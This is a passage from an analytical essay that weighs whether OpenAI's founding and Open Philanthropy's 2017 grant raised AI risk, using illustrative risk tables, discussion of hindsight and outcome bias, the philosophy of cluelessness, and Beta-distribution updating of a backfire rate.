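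Legitimation covers the people the grant encouraged to work at OpenAI and later labs. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that people who joined OpenAI from the effective altruism movement had brought AI forward by six months to three years. The commenter thought the $30 million itself had mattered far less, and that the grant was not the reason most of these people worked there. If the grant's endorsement accounted for 5% of a one-year acceleration, it brought AI forward by 0.6 months, a loss of 0.15 points at the critic's rate. The critic's figure below is twice that, to allow for effects on other labs.

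| | Severe critic | Defender | Someone who thinks OpenAI changed little |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total | +9.0 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Grant's share of influence | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| OpenAI's total × share | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.001 |
| Legitimation | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| What the board seat achieved | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| **Change in risk** | **+0.48** | **−0.14** | **+0.001** |

Multiplying OpenAI's total by 1% or 2% shrinks it so much that legitimation and the board seat largely determine whether the grant's total is positive or negative. Someone who is sure that OpenAI was a disaster could still approve of the grant if Karnofsky's work on the board lowered the risk by more than 0.48 points, which would have required making OpenAI about 5% less harmful. If Karnofsky achieved nothing, the defender's total becomes +0.01, so someone who is glad that OpenAI exists could still think the grant was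 a mistake.

Whether the grant's score is positive or negative depends heavily on the estimated effect of the board seat, which is also the hardest input to check and has the least public evidence behind it. In the same discussion, Moskovitz wrote that it is generally "pretty tough" to establish what difference one director made.

### Judging the decisions apart from their results

Even with a correct total, we could not judge from it alone whether the founders and the grant-makers chose well. We also have to ask which harms they could have foreseen, whether they had cheaper options, and whether they set a stopping rule, meaning a result they agreed in advance would make them quit or change course.

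Karnofsky described a reasonable standard in his 2023 interview with Patel. He thought a funder should study the downsides of a big decision until further study stopped being worthwhile, though it did not have to avoid harm at all costs. He also thought it would be irresponsible to enter a field on a theory that a little more research would have shown to be wrong.

Open Philanthropy researched OpenAI extensively before making the grant, but its write-up left out the danger of a race, which Scott Alexander had already described. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would not be surprised if it disagreed with OpenAI's leaders in future, which makes it harder to excuse not publishing a plan for what Karnofsky would do if a disagreement became serious.

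Open Philanthropy also had cheaper options, such as funding only safety research at OpenAI or giving more to MIRI. Neither would have bought a seat on the board, so how much better they were depends again on what Karnofsky did on the board.

The founders deserve more leniency for what they failed to foresee, since most of the direct warnings came after the launch. They could have supported safety research, as Musk was already doing through the Future of Life Institute, without building a rival to DeepMind. But that would have done nothing to stop Google from controlling AGI, the danger that worried them most.

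The grant had a better stopping rule than the founding, because Open Philanthropy set a fixed term and a test for renewal. But Karnofsky stayed on the board after the term ended, and the public never learned whether OpenAI had passed the test. The founders do not seem to have said in 2015 what would make them close OpenAI. They could have promised, for example, to stop training frontier models if they came to depend on investors, or if Google accepted binding outside oversight of DeepMind.

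Two common biases distort these judgements. The first is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once we know how something turned out, that it was easy to predict. In 2018 Musk gave OpenAI no chance of being relevant without dramatic changes, though it may now seem obvious that it would set off a boom. A good precaution is to count only warnings made before the outcome. Hoffman objected to the endorsement within weeks of the grant, so that harm was foreseeable in 2017. Somebody who first objected in 2023 may be just as right about the harm, but their objection isn't evidence that Open Philanthropy could have foreseen it.

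Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result depended on luck. On 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the grant still seemed "like a good bet". Within days Altman was back, two safety-minded directors had lost their seats, and the grant looked much worse, although what Open Philanthropy had known in March 2017 had not changed.

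Both biases can also make people look better than they should. A funder that backs enough unlikely projects will sometimes see one succeed, so Open Philanthropy may look more far-sighted than it was for having predicted OpenAI's importance.

### Whether anyone could have known

Some philosophers doubt that we can judge any action by its consequences. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are ignorant of nearly all the effects of what we do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) summarizes his reasoning that many actions, including some that seem trivial, change which people will later exist. Those people change other lives in ways that nobody can trace, so the effects we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total.

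In *Cluelessness*, Greaves uses the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when both people reach every later point on their way home, which delays or hurries many strangers. Some of those strangers will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is very likely to change which child they have. The child who is born will do things throughout their life that the other would not have done.

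Greaves argues that an action's distant effects neither fade away nor fully cancel out. They don't fade because the number of changed lives grows with each generation, and the good and bad effects cancel only partly. Suppose an action has n later effects, each as large as the one we can foresee and equally likely to be good or bad. The average size of their sum is about √(2n/π) times the size of the foreseeable effect. For 10,000 effects, that is about 80 times.

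She accepts that we can therefore never be much more than 50% confident that one action will turn out better than another, but she thinks we can still choose by expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, and so might leaving her at the kerb. If the two stories are equally plausible, we should give them the same probability, and they make no difference to the choice.

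Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The rule can give contradictory probabilities. If you know only that someone will take a book with a plain cover from a shelf, you might divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a probability of ½. Or you might list n colours and give red 1/n. Greaves answers that we should limit the rule rather than abandon it. We rightly use it for a coin we know nothing about, and she argues that the statistics behind medical trials need something similar.

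She calls cases like the old lady's "simple cluelessness" and thinks they are harmless. Complex cluelessness, which is more serious, arises when we have some reason to think an action's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than the alternative's, some reason to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. For example, distributing bednets against malaria saves children's lives, which probably changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect could be greater than the benefit to the children.

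Greaves tentatively suggests that someone in this position should hold a set of probability estimates instead of one. The three columns for OpenAI's founding resemble a small set of such estimates, since they differ in sign. Greaves compares several rules for acting on such a set. Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so founding OpenAI and not founding it were both permissible. Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so neither choice was permissible.

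The restrictive rule is useless here, because the founders had to do one or the other. The liberal rule has a drawback too. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) argued that such a rule seems to conflict with many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed, because the indirect effects of our actions are so important and so hard to understand. A funder that used the rule to excuse the OpenAI grant would find it hard to argue that its other grants were any better than the alternatives.

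Simple cluelessness doesn't prevent scoring OpenAI. Founding it in San Francisco must have changed who met whom there, and therefore who will be alive in 2100, but nobody had any reason to expect those changes to be good or bad. Complex cluelessness is a problem for scoring some of the longer-run effects. ChatGPT may have led governments to handle AI better for decades, or it may have started a rivalry between America and China that will outlast the technology. There are reasonable arguments for both and no accepted way to weigh them.

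But most of the harms that critics allege are ordinary. A serious competitor can make the others hurry, and other people can use published methods. Both effects take only a few years to appear, and people specifically warned OpenAI about both. Almost nobody expected the cost of computing to bring back the profit motive, but a better budget could have revealed that problem in 2015. The remaining dispute is mainly about how large these harms were and whether the benefits outweighed them, and better records could narrow it.

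Karnofsky's views also make cluelessness a poor defence of the grant. He told Patel that he assumes almost nothing he can do about the long-run future will make sense. He made an exception for AI because it might come soon enough for some actions to have predictable effects. A funder that trusts its predictions of the benefits enough to spend $30 million should be able to predict some of the harms too.

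### Recording the two cases

*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) replies to Lenman that even if we can't trace the effects of a single action, we can learn which patterns of action tend to turn out better. Similarly, a funder considering a new safety intervention would want to know how often earlier ones backfired by raising the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's founding and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant could be recorded in a data set of past interventions, each with an illustrative probability of 0.6 that it backfired.

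| Field | Founding | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2015 | March 2017 |
| Aim | A counterweight to Google | Influence on OpenAI's safety and governance work |
| Comparison world | Google leads for longer, and other rivals appear | OpenAI has $30 million less and a different director |
| Probability that it raised the risk | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Change in risk, in points | −1 to +9 | −0.14 to +0.48 |
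| Date of assessment | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Reason for inclusion | Notoriety | Notoriety |
| Shared cause | OpenAI's later conduct | OpenAI's later conduct |

Including cases because they are notorious would badly distort the measured rate of backfiring. Suppose people carry out 100 interventions and 20 of them backfire. Half of the 20 become notorious, but only 5% of the other 80 do. Someone who collects the notorious cases will find 10 that backfired and 4 that didn't, and will conclude that 71% of interventions backfire when the true figure is 20%. To avoid this, the collector should choose a list before looking at the results, such as every grant that Open Philanthropy made for AI risk between 2015 and 2020. That list would include the grants to MIRI and many obscure ones, as well as the one to OpenAI. Leaving out the obscure grants would distort the rate again, even though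 they are harder to score because fewer people have investigated them.

The verdict on a case also depends on when it is assessed. In December 2018, three years after its founding, OpenAI might have looked like a minor lab with no clear effect on risk in either direction. Seven years after the founding, ChatGPT had been out for only days. A collector who assesses each case when it is in the news will catch some at their worst moment, so it is fairer to assess all of them at fixed intervals, such as five and ten years after the decision. The grant's ten-year assessment would fall in March 2027. Even ten years may be too short, since the catastrophe that these interventions aimed to prevent could still be ahead.

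The two cases are also not independent. Nearly everything that makes the founding look bad, from the ChatGPT launch to the dismissal of Altman, also makes the grant look bad. Some people, including Moskovitz, were involved in both. Recording the founding and the grant as two full cases would therefore count some of the evidence twice.

### Updating the rate

A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Beta(2, 8) roughly describes the beliefs of someone who has seen ten interventions, two of which backfired. Its mean is 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.20. For each new case, we add 1 to the first number if the intervention backfired or 1 to the second if it did not.

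With OpenAI we don't know which to do, so a case with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the first number and 0.4 to the second. If the founding and the grant are independent, the result is Beta(3.2, 8.8), with a mean of 3.2 / 12, or about 0.27. If they count as a single case, it is Beta(2.6, 8.4), with a mean of 2.6 / 11, or about 0.24. Since the two overlap heavily but not completely, a collector might count them as one and a half cases, which gives about 0.25. The choice makes little difference here, but the error would grow if the collector treated ten decisions about OpenAI as independent.

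Fractional counts are an approximation, because a case either backfired or it didn't. A 60% chance of Beta(3, 8) and a 40% chance of Beta(2, 9) describes the single case more accurately. The mean is still 0.24, but the standard deviation is 0.130 instead of 0.123, so fractional counts make the estimate look slightly more certain than it should.

A larger error is possible if the person who coded the case ignored the base rate. The sums above are right only if that person started from a 20% chance of backfiring and found enough evidence to raise it to 60%. Someone who went from 50% to 60% had much weaker evidence, which favoured backfiring by only 1.5 to 1. That evidence would raise a 20% chance to about 27%, and one such case would raise the mean from 0.20 to only about 0.21.

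The rate also doesn't measure the size of the effects. If nine interventions each lower the risk by half a point and the tenth raises it by 9 points, only 10% of them backfire, but together they raise the risk by 4.5 points. A funder would therefore do better estimating a separate rate for interventions that build frontier AI, since one of those can do far more damage than a failed research grant. But there are only a handful of these, and they are far from independent, since the founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence came from OpenAI.
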